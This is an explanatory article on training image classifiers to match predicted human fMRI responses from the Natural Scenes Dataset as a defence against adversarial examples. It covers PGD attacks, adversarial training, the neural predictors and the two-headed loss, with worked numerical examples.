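# Training image classifiers to match human fMRI responses as a defence against adversarial attacks

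## What problem is brain-guided training meant to solve?

Brain-guided training, also known as neural guidance, trains an image classifier to predict both the correct label of each picture and the response that picture would produce in a region of the human visual cortex. It is meant to protect the classifier against adversarial examples, which are images that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier gets them wrong while a person still sees the same object. In *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness* (2024), Shao, Ma and colleagues used brain responses recorded with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026), Shao, Ren and colleagues investigated why the method works.

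### From image to label

An image classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers. At 224 × 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), and with three colour values per pixel, the grid holds 150,528 numbers. A convolutional network passes these numbers through a series of layers to produce a label. Each convolutional layer contains filters, which are small grids of weights. The network slides each filter across the image, multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and stores the sum, producing a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. Later layers apply filters to these maps to detect larger and more complex patterns, and pooling steps shrink the maps along the way.

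In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used a small network to classify handwritten digits. It has one layer of 32 filters and one of 64, each followed by a pooling step that keeps only the largest value in every 2 × 2 block, and then a layer of 1,024 units. A final layer computes ten different weighted sums of the 1,024 units' outputs, one for each digit, and the softmax function converts these ten scores into probabilities.

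The 1,024 numbers are the network's feature vector, which the penultimate layer produces. In ResNet-18, the deeper network that Shao and colleagues trained, the last convolutional block produces 512 maps, and averaging each map gives a feature vector of 512 numbers. The final layer computes its scores from the feature vector alone, so two pictures with nearly the same vector get nearly the same scores, whatever their pixels look like. This makes the penultimate layer a natural place to intervene.

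Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. It does this using the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Extending the same calculation back to the input image shows how much the loss would change if each *pixel* changed slightly, and most attacks start with this information.

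### Adversarial examples

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network misclassify it. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, whose pixel values range from 0 to 1, the digits became hardly readable, but a network still classified about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

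Later work mostly fixes the size of the change and asks for the most damaging one. For an image x with correct label y, a classifier f and a loss L, the attacker looks for the perturbation τ that solves

maximise L(f(x + τ), y), subject to ‖τ‖ ≤ ε

where ε is the perturbation bound and ‖τ‖ is a norm, a measure of the size of τ. Two norms are common. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length: square all the changes, add them up and take the root. They can rank the same perturbations in opposite orders. Shifting all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture by 4/255, or four brightness steps, gives an ℓ∞ norm of about 0.016 and an ℓ2 norm of about 6.1. Turning one value from fully dark to fully bright gives 1 on both. An ℓ∞ bound thus permits a faint change everywhere and forbids a strong one anywhere, and 4/255 is a common setting in ImageNet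 tests.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a single weighted sum to explain how such a faint change can matter. Suppose a unit has n weights of average size m, and the attacker shifts each input by ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative. The unit's output then rises by ε × m × n. With 150,528 weights of average size 0.01 and a change of one brightness step, the rise is about 5.9. Random noise of the same strength would mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply.

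Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that most of the later experiments use, applies this idea repeatedly. It starts from a random point within the bound. At each small step, it computes the gradient of the loss for every pixel value, moves the value by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, and clips the result back inside the bound. The example below is invented, but its bound of 8 and step of 2, on the scale from 0 to 255, are the settings Mądry and colleagues used when training on small colour photographs.

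| Original value | After random start | Gradient of the loss | After a step of 2 | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 125 | +0.80 | 127 | 127 |
| 64 | 57 | −0.02 | 55 | 56 |
| 200 | 203 | −1.30 | 201 | 201 |
| 254 | 255 | +0.40 | 257 | 255 |

The value that began at 64 stops at 56, the lowest it may go, and the one that began at 254 stops at the top of the brightness scale. Under an ℓ∞ bound each value has its own allowance, so the step uses only the sign of the gradient, and even a value with a gradient of −0.02 moves as far as its allowance permits. Under an ℓ2 bound the values share one allowance, so the attacker steps along the gradient itself and uses more of it on the values where changes do more harm. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of the full size ε.

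Even a brief PGD search can make a classifier confidently wrong. Shao and colleagues show a photograph of a llama that an ordinarily trained classifier labelled a "Komodo lizard" with 99.63% confidence after PGD with a bound of 0.015, a little under four brightness steps. A classifier's accuracy under PGD is only an upper limit on its accuracy against the best possible attack, because the search can miss damaging perturbations. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images per dataset and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This suggests, but does not guarantee, that one run is usually representative of what gradient-based searches can find.

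### White-box and transfer attacks

PGD needs the gradient, which depends on the classifier's weights. An attack by someone who has those weights is called a white-box attack. In a transfer attack, an attacker without the weights builds adversarial examples on a different network and hopes they also work on the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) describes how to train a substitute network on the labels the target gives to carefully chosen inputs.

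Attacks transfer between separately trained networks because the networks share many weaknesses. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that the proportion of adversarial examples that transfer ranges from a few per cent to almost all, depending on the two models and the data. In early digit experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, error rates ranged from 2% for one pair of networks to 87% for another.

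A defence that has been tested only against transfer attacks may offer little protection against a white-box attack. One network that Mądry and colleagues had hardened classified 87.3% of unaltered photographs correctly. It scored 86.0% in a transfer attack, which used PGD examples built on an ordinarily trained copy of the network, but only 45.8% in a white-box attack, which used 20 steps of PGD aimed at its own weights.

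### The standard defence and its price

The network in that comparison had gone through adversarial training, the most widely studied family of defences. The principle is to attack the network while it is learning and to train it on the results. In the formulation of Mądry and colleagues, training looks for the weights θ that solve

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over allowed τ of L(f(x + τ), y) ]

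The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the images it finds. In an early version, Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean digits and the loss on digits altered by the fast gradient sign method. The error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. PGD later replaced this one-step attack because networks trained on large one-step perturbations overfitted to them and had no resistance to PGD.

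Brain-guided training has to compete with adversarial training, an effective defence that has since improved a great deal on ImageNet. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists an adversarially trained network, Swin-L, that correctly classifies 79.7% of clean images and 62.3% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at a perturbation bound of 4/255.

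Adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training. With seven PGD steps per image, each weight update takes roughly eight gradient calculations instead of one. It also tends to reduce accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The 30 ImageNet models among them were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on clean images than ordinary models of the same or the closest standard architecture, with individual results ranging from 20.5 points worse to 0.4 points better. The person training the network must also decide in advance which perturbations count as allowed, and the formal guarantee covers only those.

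A classifier that withstands attack does not necessarily sort images as people do. Reznik and colleagues used four robust classifiers to generate 1,008 pictures, each of which a pair of them labelled differently, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Because the two models in a pair always gave opposite answers, their agreement with participants had to average 50%. A fairer measure comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Adversarial training can apparently produce resistance without producing human-like categories. Brain-guided training uses no adversarial examples and instead aims for a human-like representation, in the hope that resistance will follow.

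### What a brain scan supplies

An fMRI scanner detects changes in blood oxygen that follow the firing of nerve cells, not the firing itself. Active cells use oxygen, and nearby blood vessels respond by delivering more oxygen-rich blood than the cells consume. Haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in the blood, disturbs a magnetic field less when it is loaded with oxygen, so the signal from that spot rises slightly. The signal peaks roughly five seconds after a picture appears and takes longer still to fade, whereas the visual cortex starts to respond within about a tenth of a second.

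The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and records one signal from each. In the recordings that Shao and colleagues used, a voxel measures 1.8 millimetres along each side, which is small for fMRI but still large enough to contain tens of thousands of nerve cells. A statistical model reduces each voxel's rise and fall in signal to a single number per picture. The numbers from all the voxels in one brain area, called a region of interest, form a list that describes how that area responded to the picture. The penultimate layer of a classifier also produces a list of numbers for each picture, so training can push the classifier's list towards the brain's.

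Such a list contains no timing information. Shao and colleagues point out that fMRI is too slow to show whether a response in an early visual area reflects the first wave of signals from the eye or later feedback from areas further along in visual processing.

The areas of interest are in the ventral visual stream, a chain of regions that supports object recognition. It begins with the primary visual cortex, V1, at the back of the head and continues through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex. Cells in V1 respond to local details such as the orientation of an edge. Further along, responses depend more on which object is present and less on its position, size or angle, so a simple rule can separate categories more easily.

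### The argument for using the brain

The case for brain-guided training combines an observation about people with two claims that go beyond it:

1. People resist the perturbations that defeat image classifiers.
2. The areas of the ventral stream represent images in a way that supports this resistance.
3. A network pushed towards that representation during training may inherit the resistance.

The observation that adversarial images do not usually fool people is well founded. Most adversarial perturbations are designed to be almost invisible, and Shao and colleagues (2026) add that even plainly visible ones do not fool people under natural viewing conditions. However, the comparison with classifiers is not quite like for like. An attacker computes a perturbation from the classifier's own gradients, but nobody has the gradients of a human brain, so showing a person an adversarial image is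 equivalent to a transfer attack. Researchers who have searched for images that mislead human vision have had some success, and Shao and colleagues do not claim that people are immune.

The claim about the ventral stream is a hypothesis. It rests on the finding that responses to objects become more stable along the stream, but they are stable under natural changes, such as a new viewpoint or a different size, and an adversarial perturbation is not a natural change. Human resistance might also depend partly on the optics of the eye, eye movements or feedback, which a single list of numbers derived from a scan would capture poorly or not at all. Whether cortical responses themselves stay stable under attack is an empirical question.

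Even if the ventral stream works as the hypothesis says, the claim that a classifier can inherit its robustness still needs testing. A classifier could match brain responses to ordinary photographs but respond quite differently from the brain to slightly altered versions of them, which are the images an attacker uses. The match is also approximate because fMRI recordings are noisy and coarse, and the part of the representation they capture may not be the part that protects people.

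If the ventral stream builds up its resistance stage by stage, guidance from later areas should protect a classifier more than guidance from V1. Shao and colleagues tested this prediction by training a separate network with guidance from each of seven brain areas.

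## How are brain responses obtained for images nobody saw in the scanner?

Brain-guided training needs a brain response for every photograph in the training set, and no scanning study has recorded nearly enough responses. Shao and colleagues took most of their data from one person, Subject 1 of the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), who viewed about 10,000 photographs. They trained their main classifiers on 50 ImageNet categories, or about 64,000 photographs at ImageNet's average category size. They could not have trained on the scanned photographs alone, because most of those show several objects and do not fit a single ImageNet label.

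Shao and colleagues therefore trained seven separate networks, called neural predictors, each to estimate how one brain area would respond to any photograph. The classifier learns from these estimates, not from the recordings.

### The recordings

NSD is a public collection of fMRI recordings made with a 7-tesla scanner, whose magnet is more than twice as strong as a typical hospital scanner's. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) calls it the largest open dataset of its kind. Eight people viewed a total of 73,000 photographs, all cropped from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes. About 1,000 of the photographs were shown to all eight people, and each of the others to only one person. *Beyond Grid-Locked Voxels* (2025) reports that each person completed tens of thousands of trials over a year, compared with a few hundred in most studies.

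The number of trials per person matters because Shao and colleagues fitted their predictors to one brain at a time. The visual cortex folds differently in each person, so a voxel in one brain has no exact counterpart in another, which makes it difficult to pool recordings from several people. They chose Subject 1 because that person's recordings had the least noise. They repeated the main experiments with Subjects 2, 5 and 7, the only other participants who completed every session.

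Subject 1's data covered 9,841 different photographs. Of these, 8,420 appeared three times, 1,069 twice and 352 once. The repeats were uneven because the organisers of the Algonauts challenge, a competition to predict brain responses, held back some sessions. Shao and colleagues trained the predictors on 8,859 photographs and tested them on the other 982, which came from the set common to all participants.

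### From a scan to a list of numbers

The blood-oxygen signal is slow, so the response to one photograph has not faded when the next appears. A general linear model separates the overlapping responses. It treats a voxel's signal at time t as a sum:

signal(t) = Σ βₖ × h(t − tₖ) + nuisance terms + noise

Here tₖ is the time when photograph k appeared, and h is the haemodynamic response function, the typical rise and fall of the signal after a picture. The number βₖ is the strength of the voxel's response on that trial, as a percentage change in signal. The nuisance terms account for variation from other sources, such as slow drift in the scanner.

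To see how the responses are separated, suppose a voxel's response peaks 5 seconds after a picture appears and falls to half that height 9 seconds after the picture appears. Picture A appears at 0 seconds and picture B at 4 seconds. At 5 seconds the signal is 2% above its resting level, and nearly all of that comes from A, because B appeared only a second earlier. At 9 seconds the signal is 2.5% above rest. A's response has halved to 1%, so the other 1.5% comes from B. The estimates are β = 2 for A and β = 1.5 for B.

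NSD's processing software solves the same problem for thousands of trials and voxels. The version that Shao and colleagues used fits a separate response curve to each voxel, because blood vessels react at different speeds in different places. It also applies ridge regression, which pulls the estimates towards zero. Without ridge regression, two neighbouring trials can receive large, opposite estimates merely because their responses overlap.

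Three steps turn these β values into a training target:

1. **Selecting voxels.** An anatomical atlas gives the probable location of each visual area. Shao and colleagues kept the voxels that fell inside an area and also inside NSD's own map of cortex that responded to the pictures. Their β values form the list for one trial.
2. **Averaging repeats.** Where a photograph had appeared more than once, they averaged its lists. If the noise on each trial is independent, averaging three trials cuts the noise variance to a third.
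3. **Compressing the list.** Neighbouring voxels often rise and fall together, so a list with one number per voxel contains much repetition. Principal component analysis finds the patterns of activity that account for most of the variation between photographs, then describes each response by how strongly each pattern is present. Shao and colleagues kept enough patterns to cover 95% of the variance.

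They derived the patterns from the training photographs alone and then applied them to the test photographs. Including the test responses would have leaked information about them into the targets and made the predictors look more accurate than they were.

The compression can leave some noise in the data. Principal component analysis ranks patterns by their variance, whatever its source, so noise that many voxels share can remain after a 95% cut-off.

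### Training the predictor

Each predictor is a ResNet-18, the same type of network as the classifier it will later guide. Shao and colleagues resized its final layer to give one output for each number in the brain target (1,084 for V1) instead of one per category, and removed the softmax function. Training then looked for the weights φ that solve

minimise over φ: (1/n) Σ ‖g(xᵢ) − yᵢ‖²

where g is the predictor, xᵢ is a photograph, yᵢ is the recorded response to it and n is the number of photographs. The loss is the average squared Euclidean distance between predicted and recorded responses.

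The squared-error loss pushes the predictor towards the response that would remain if the noise averaged out. If the same picture produces responses of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 on different trials, the single prediction with the smallest squared error is their mean, 1.0. A good prediction can therefore be closer to an area's typical response than a single recording is. But when the network cannot predict from the pixels how two photographs' effects on the brain differ, its predictions for both move towards the average response and the difference is lost.

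Shao and colleagues trained the predictors and then froze their weights. A frozen predictor estimates the brain response to any photograph in a fraction of a second. These estimates are the targets for an added loss term during the classifier's training.

### How accurate are the predictions?

Shao and colleagues measured the predictors' accuracy on the 982 test photographs using Pearson's correlation. A correlation of 1 means that predicted and recorded responses rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The predictors for all seven areas scored well above zero, and the most accurate was the one for TO, an area towards the side of the brain.

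For comparison, Shao and colleagues trained predictors for V1 and TO on shuffled data, in which each photograph was paired with the response to a different one. On correctly matched pairs, these predictors' correlations were close to zero. A network trained on mismatched pairs can still learn an area's average response, so the near-zero scores show that knowing the average is not enough to do well on this test. The properly trained predictors must therefore have learned how responses vary from picture to picture. Shao and colleagues discarded the shuffled predictors after this check. Their classifier experiments use a different shuffled control, in which properly trained predictors are given the wrong photographs.

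Even a perfect predictor would not reach a correlation of 1, because part of every recording is noise that has nothing to do with the photograph. The noise ceiling measures how much of the data a model could possibly explain. It is the share of a voxel's variance that comes from the pictures:

noise ceiling = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance / m)

where m is the number of trials averaged for each picture. Repeats make it possible to calculate. When a person views the same photograph three times, any differences between the three responses must be noise, and subtracting the noise variance from the total leaves the signal variance.

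A hypothetical voxel with a signal variance of 0.2 and a noise variance of 0.8 has a noise ceiling of 20% for single trials. The best possible correlation is the square root of the ceiling, about 0.45. Averaging three trials raises the ceiling to about 43% and the best possible correlation to about 0.65, although the brain's response is the same.

In Subject 1, the mean noise ceiling in V1 was 31%. A ceiling of 31% corresponds to a best possible correlation of about 0.56. The standard deviation across voxels was 24 percentage points, so some voxels carried far more usable signal than others. Most other areas had similar means, but TO reached 43%, which complicates comparisons between areas.

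In *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models*, McNeal, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025) fitted a range of models to NSD responses in higher visual areas, and all of them achieved correlations above 0.46 on new photographs. A correlation of 0.46 accounts for 21% of the variance, which would be about two thirds of what a model could explain in a voxel with a ceiling of 31%.

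### From MSCOCO to ImageNet

The predictors were trained and tested on MSCOCO photographs, but they are used on the ImageNet photographs that the classifiers learn from. Their accuracy was therefore measured on a different kind of picture. MSCOCO scenes tend to be crowded, while a typical ImageNet photograph centres on one object.

Shao and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by choosing the 50 categories that a ResNet-101, a larger network already trained on ImageNet, assigned most often to the NSD photographs. This makes the predictors' task easier, but it does not show how accurate they are on the new photographs. Subject 1's recordings cannot be used to check this, because that person viewed only MSCOCO photographs. The Generic Object Decoding dataset, which *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* also used, has responses to 1,250 ImageNet pictures, but they come from five other people and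 so could provide only an indirect check.

A second set of experiments used CIFAR-100, whose photographs are 32 × 32 pixels, whereas the NSD photographs were 227 × 227. Shao and colleagues therefore shrank the MSCOCO photographs and trained seven new predictors. They reduced the filters in the first layer from 7 × 7 to 3 × 3 and moved them one pixel at a time instead of two, to preserve more of the small images' detail. The brain responses still came from a person looking at the full-size photographs, so the new predictors had to estimate responses to detail that was lost when the photographs were shrunk.

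### A network's estimate of the brain

The classifier is trained on predicted brain responses rather than recorded ones, so its targets reflect both the brain data and the network that makes the predictions. Training one network to reproduce another's outputs is an established technique called knowledge distillation, and it can change the copying network's behaviour even without brain data. Here both networks are ResNet-18s. Any tendency this architecture gives the predictor, such as relying on texture where people rely on shape, may end up in the targets and be easy for the classifier to copy.

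Two comparisons by Shao and colleagues limit this concern. They guided one classifier with an untrained predictor whose weights were random, and it was about as vulnerable as an unguided classifier, so the outputs of just any ResNet-18 are not enough. The shuffled controls, which received realistic predictions for the wrong photographs, did no better. Neither comparison tests whether a *trained* network would help regardless of what it had learned. Testing that would require training a ResNet-18 on the same 8,859 photographs with a target unrelated to the brain, such as the names of the objects in them, and using its outputs as guidance. None of the four comparison models in the 2024 experiments was guided this way.

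The differences between brain areas are better evidence that the recordings matter. All seven predictors share an architecture, a set of photographs and a training procedure, so if classifiers guided by different areas reliably differ in robustness, the cause must be the brain data. The difference could come from what an area represents or from how cleanly the scanner recorded it.

*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) compared other models that predict brain responses from stimuli, known as encoding models. The researchers took 14 existing networks, left the weights unchanged, and fitted a weighted sum of each network's features to NSD responses in brain areas that prefer faces, bodies or scenes. The resulting models predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. However, the small image changes that most altered each model's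 predictions were largely unrelated across models, and a change that strongly affected one model usually had little effect on another. The recordings constrained the models' predictions for ordinary photographs, but how those predictions changed when the images were slightly altered depended mostly on the underlying network.

### Can a fragile predictor teach robustness?

A more awkward problem is that encoding models are themselves vulnerable to adversarial attacks. McNeal and colleagues attacked theirs with image changes of at most 3/255, or three brightness steps, which are too small for people to notice. All the models were highly sensitive to these changes and often gave very different predictions for nearly identical images. Shao and colleagues compared their guided classifiers at similar bounds, from 0.007 to 0.011, or roughly two to three brightness steps.

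The attack works like PGD on a classifier, except that it aims at a predicted brain response r instead of a label:

sensitivity = maximum over allowed τ of |r(x + τ) − r(x)|

McNeal and Ratan Murty ran the procedure twice for each image, once to raise the prediction and once to lower it, and kept the larger change. In one example, a barely visible perturbation to a picture of a face pushed the predicted response of a face-selective area to the extreme end of its range. When they shuffled the perturbation into random noise, it had almost no effect.

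Models built on adversarially trained networks were much steadier. The earlier report, a conference abstract, reported that adversarial training reduced the accuracy of brain predictions, while the later paper describes the accuracies as similar. The abstract also reports a remedy that takes less computation, in which each brain prediction uses only a few of the network's features. This improved robustness by up to 51% (a median across predictions) and preserved accuracy.

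Nobody in these studies attacked the predictors that Shao and colleagues built, and the result may not apply to them. McNeal and Ratan Murty fitted only a final weighted sum, using 485 photographs, whereas Shao and colleagues trained whole networks on 8,859. Still, Shao and colleagues trained on unaltered photographs with no defence against attack, so it would be surprising if their predictors were robust. McNeal and Ratan Murty also acknowledge that nobody knows how far such targeted noise would move real voxel responses.

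A classifier could learn robustness from the predictors even if they are fragile, because training uses their predictions only for unaltered photographs. The predictor and the classifier receive the same photograph and the loss compares their outputs, so it doesn't depend on how the predictor would respond to a slightly altered version.

A one-dimensional example makes the point. Let the position x stand for an image, and let the training images lie at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. Suppose the predictor computes

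g(x) = x + 0.1 × sin(20πx)

The sine term is zero at every training image, so the predictor outputs x there, and a classifier whose neural head also outputs x matches it exactly on those images. Shifting any training image by 0.01 changes the classifier's output by 0.01 and the predictor's by about 0.07. The classifier can therefore match every target without acquiring the predictor's sensitivity to small changes.

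If instead the predictor computed x and the classifier's neural head computed the wavy function, the two would match just as well on the training images, but the classifier would be the fragile one. Guidance includes no altered images that would reveal the difference.

Any protection that a classifier gains from guidance must therefore come from how the targets arrange clean photographs relative to one another. If the predicted responses place two pictures of dogs close together and a picture of a bus far away, a classifier that reproduces this arrangement may have to rely on features that are harder for an attack to disturb. A test would be to guide two classifiers with predictors that are equally accurate but differ in their sensitivity to attack. If both classifiers became equally robust, the arrangement of clean photographs would be the more likely source of the gain. If the less sensitive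 predictor produced the more robust classifier, the predictor's sensitivity to attack would be limiting what guidance can achieve.

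## How does the penalty change the classifier's training?

The frozen predictor supplies a target brain response for every training photograph. To use these targets, Shao and colleagues gave the classifier a second output layer and added one term to its loss. The classifier still learns to name the object, but its features must also carry enough information to predict a brain area's response.

### One backbone, two heads

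The guided classifier is a ResNet-18 with three parts. The backbone is everything up to and including the penultimate layer, which outputs 512 features. The task head is the usual final layer, which uses those features to compute one score for each of the 50 categories. The neural head uses the same features to compute one output for each number in the brain target. Both heads are single linear layers, so each output is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant.

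For V1, whose target has 1,084 numbers, the neural head has 556,092 adjustable values, compared with 25,650 in the task head. Training looks for the weights that solve

minimise over θ₁, θ₂, θ₃: (1/N) Σ [ ℓ(fᵗ(zᵢ), yᵢ) + α × ‖fⁿ(zᵢ) − g(xᵢ)‖² ], where zᵢ = fˢ(xᵢ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- xᵢ is a photograph, yᵢ is its correct label (no longer a recorded response, as in the predictor's loss) and N is the number of photographs.
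- fˢ is the shared backbone, with weights θ₁, and zᵢ is the list of 512 features it computes.
- fᵗ is the task head, with weights θ₂.
- ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label.
- fⁿ is the neural head, with weights θ₃.
- g is the frozen predictor. Its weights are not among those that training adjusts, so the classifier cannot reduce the loss by moving the target.
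- α sets how much the brain term counts relative to the classification term.

### One image by hand

Suppose the classifier gives the correct category a probability of 0.7, so the cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.7, or 0.357. Suppose also that the brain target has only three numbers.

| Frozen predictor | Neural head | Difference | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.09 |
| −0.2 | 0.0 | +0.2 | 0.04 |
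| 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.01 |

The squared error is 0.14. With α = 0.5, it adds 0.07 to the loss, bringing the total for the image to 0.427. The 0.07 would remain even if the classifier became certain of the correct label.

Training then computes gradients backwards from the loss. For cross-entropy, the gradient at each category score is the category's probability, minus 1 if the category is correct. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first category correct, the gradients are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. For the brain term, the gradient at each output of the neural head is 2α times the difference in the table. With α = 0.5, the gradients are −0.3, 0.2 and −0.1.

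Each set of gradients passes back through its own head, and the two meet at the features. Take one of the 512 features, and suppose it has weights of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 in the task head and −0.4, 0.6 and 0.2 in the neural head. Its gradients are:

- from the task head: (−0.3 × 0.5) + (0.2 × −0.2) + (0.1 × 0.1) = −0.18
- from the neural head: (−0.3 × −0.4) + (0.2 × 0.6) + (−0.1 × 0.2) = +0.22
- in total: +0.04

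A negative gradient means that raising the feature would reduce the loss. Classification alone would therefore raise this feature for this image, but the brain term's opposing gradient is slightly larger, so the feature falls. If α were 0.25, the neural head's contribution would halve to 0.11, the total gradient would be −0.07 and the feature would rise.

Training adds the gradients from the two heads and passes only the total back through the backbone, so every filter there, including those in the first layer, learns from both loss terms at once. The task head learns only from the labels, and the neural head learns only from the brain targets.

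### Predicting the response without copying it

The classifier's features only have to predict the brain response through a weighted sum, so they do not have to equal it. If the backbone doubled a feature and the neural head halved the weights on it, the predicted response would stay the same. The same is true of any reversible linear mixing of the features, because the neural head can undo the mixing.

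This weakens the constraint on how the classifier arranges photographs relative to one another, and any protection has to come from that arrangement. The neural head's outputs must reproduce the arrangement in the targets, but the features may be a stretched or squashed version of it. Two groups of photographs that are far apart in the brain target could be close together in the features if the neural head's weights are large enough to separate them again. Weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, discourages extreme cases but does not rule out milder ones.

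The training objective encourages the network's features to move towards the brain's arrangement but doesn't require it. In practice, they did move that way. Shao and colleagues re-examined the guided networks in 2026, comparing distances between the penultimate features of 1,000 photographs with distances between recorded brain responses. The networks guided by V1 and V4 matched those areas better than an unguided network did.

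The size of the feature layer also limits the neural head. Its 1,084 outputs are weighted sums of 512 features, so they can vary in at most 512 independent directions and cannot match every possible target. The predictor that supplies the targets has the same limit, because it is also a ResNet-18 and computes its 1,084 outputs from 512 features. A classifier whose backbone copied the predictor's could therefore reduce the brain term to zero. Any information lost to the 512-feature bottleneck is lost when the predictor learns from the recordings. The conflict in the classifier's training arises because the same features must also separate the categories.

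Average pooling also matters, especially for V1, because each small patch of V1 responds to one part of the visual field, whereas the penultimate layer averages every feature map over all positions. Any information about location has to be encoded in the 512 averages. Shao and colleagues applied guidance at this layer for all seven areas, so a "V1-guided" network is one whose final features can predict the V1 predictor's output, not one whose early layers have been matched to V1.

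The form of the penalty also affects how to interpret the shuffled controls, in which the target comes from a randomly chosen different photograph. If the mismatched photograph changes from step to step, the neural head can do no better than predict the average response. It can do this using only its constants, with all its weights at zero, in which case it passes no gradient back to the backbone. A shuffled penalty may therefore lose most of its effect on the backbone during training. The same could happen with the untrained predictor. It gives each photograph a consistent target, but its outputs may differ so little between photographs that the constants alone can match most of them.

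### What α controls

Setting α to zero gives ordinary training. As α grows, the classifier's features move closer to those that best predict the brain target, whether or not those features help predict the labels. Shao and colleagues tuned α to balance the two tasks. They do not report the value they chose or whether it was the same for every brain area.

The effect of a given α depends on the size of the target, because the published formula sums the squared error over the target's numbers and averages only over the photographs. If every output is wrong by 0.1, the squared error is 1 for a 100-number target and 10.84 for V1's 1,084-number target. With α = 0.5, the brain term is then 0.5 for the smaller target and 5.42 for V1. For comparison, a classifier that guesses evenly among 50 categories has a cross-entropy loss of 3.91. The same α could therefore make the brain term a small part of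 the loss for one brain area and the largest part for another.

Dividing the squared error by the number of outputs would remove this dependence. Loss functions in common software often do this by default, so an α value taken from code may not fit the published formula.

The penalty's effect also depends on how widely the targets vary. Principal component analysis leaves the strongest patterns of activity with the largest variance, and Shao and colleagues describe no step that rescales them, so errors on these patterns can contribute most to the penalty. An area that is hard to predict tends to have targets close to its average response. The neural head can match such targets fairly well with its constants, which leaves less error to shape the backbone. A difference in robustness between two guided networks could therefore partly reflect how strongly the penalty acted on each, unless α was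 adjusted to compensate.

### No extra cost after training

Shao and colleagues removed the neural head before they attacked the classifiers. Each was then an ordinary ResNet-18, with the same number of weights and running time as an unguided one. PGD works only on the classification loss, so the attacker does not have to keep the predicted brain response unchanged.

The penalty makes training slower because each photograph must also pass through the frozen predictor. The predictor needs only a forward pass. A backward pass usually takes about twice as long, so the extra work is roughly a third of an ordinary training step, far less than adversarial training adds.

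### Matching similarities between images

Other researchers have used versions of the penalty that differ mainly in what the classifier can change without raising the loss. Suppose a brain area responds to four photographs with the pairs (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). A network's features are the same except that the first number is ten times larger, giving (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). A linear neural head with weights of 0.1 and 1 recovers the brain responses exactly, so the penalty used by Shao and colleagues can fall to zero.

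Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, used no neural head. They compared how similar two photographs look to the network with how similar they look to the brain:

Sᵢⱼ = (vᵢ − v̄) · (vⱼ − v̄) / (‖vᵢ − v̄‖ × ‖vⱼ − v̄‖)

penalty = [arctanh(Sᵢⱼ of the network) − arctanh(Sᵢⱼ of the brain)]²

Here vᵢ is the list of features or responses for photograph i, and v̄ is the average over all photographs. The similarity S runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The arctanh function stretches the ends of this scale, so an error of the same size gets a larger penalty near −1 or 1. A similarity of 0.9 instead of 0.8 gives a penalty of 0.14, but 0.1 instead of 0 gives only 0.01.

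In the four-photograph example, the first two photographs have a similarity of 0 in the brain and 0.98 in the network, which gives a penalty of 5.3. This loss therefore penalises the stretching that a linear head can undo. The network can still rotate the whole arrangement, or scale any photograph's difference from the average feature list, without penalty. The feature list and the list of brain responses can also have different numbers of entries, because the loss compares only the similarities between photographs.

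Li and colleagues recorded from the primary visual cortex of mice and, like Shao and colleagues, used a trained predictor to reduce the noise. Their target was a table of similarities among 5,000 photographs, which contains about 12.5 million distinct pairs. At each training step, the network first processed a batch of labelled images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and then a batch of pairs that the mice had seen. Using separate images for the brain term meant that they didn't have to predict brain responses to CIFAR-10 images, but the term never acted directly on the images the network was learning to classify. Processing both batches roughly doubled the training time.

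Li and colleagues let training determine which layers of a ResNet-18 should resemble the mouse brain. They calculated similarities at layers 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17 and combined them using trainable weights that summed to 1. One layer usually ended up with most of the weight, typically layer 5, which is near the start of the network. A penalty at layer 5 sends no gradient to later layers, so they learn from the labels alone, whereas a penalty at the penultimate layer sends gradients through the whole backbone.

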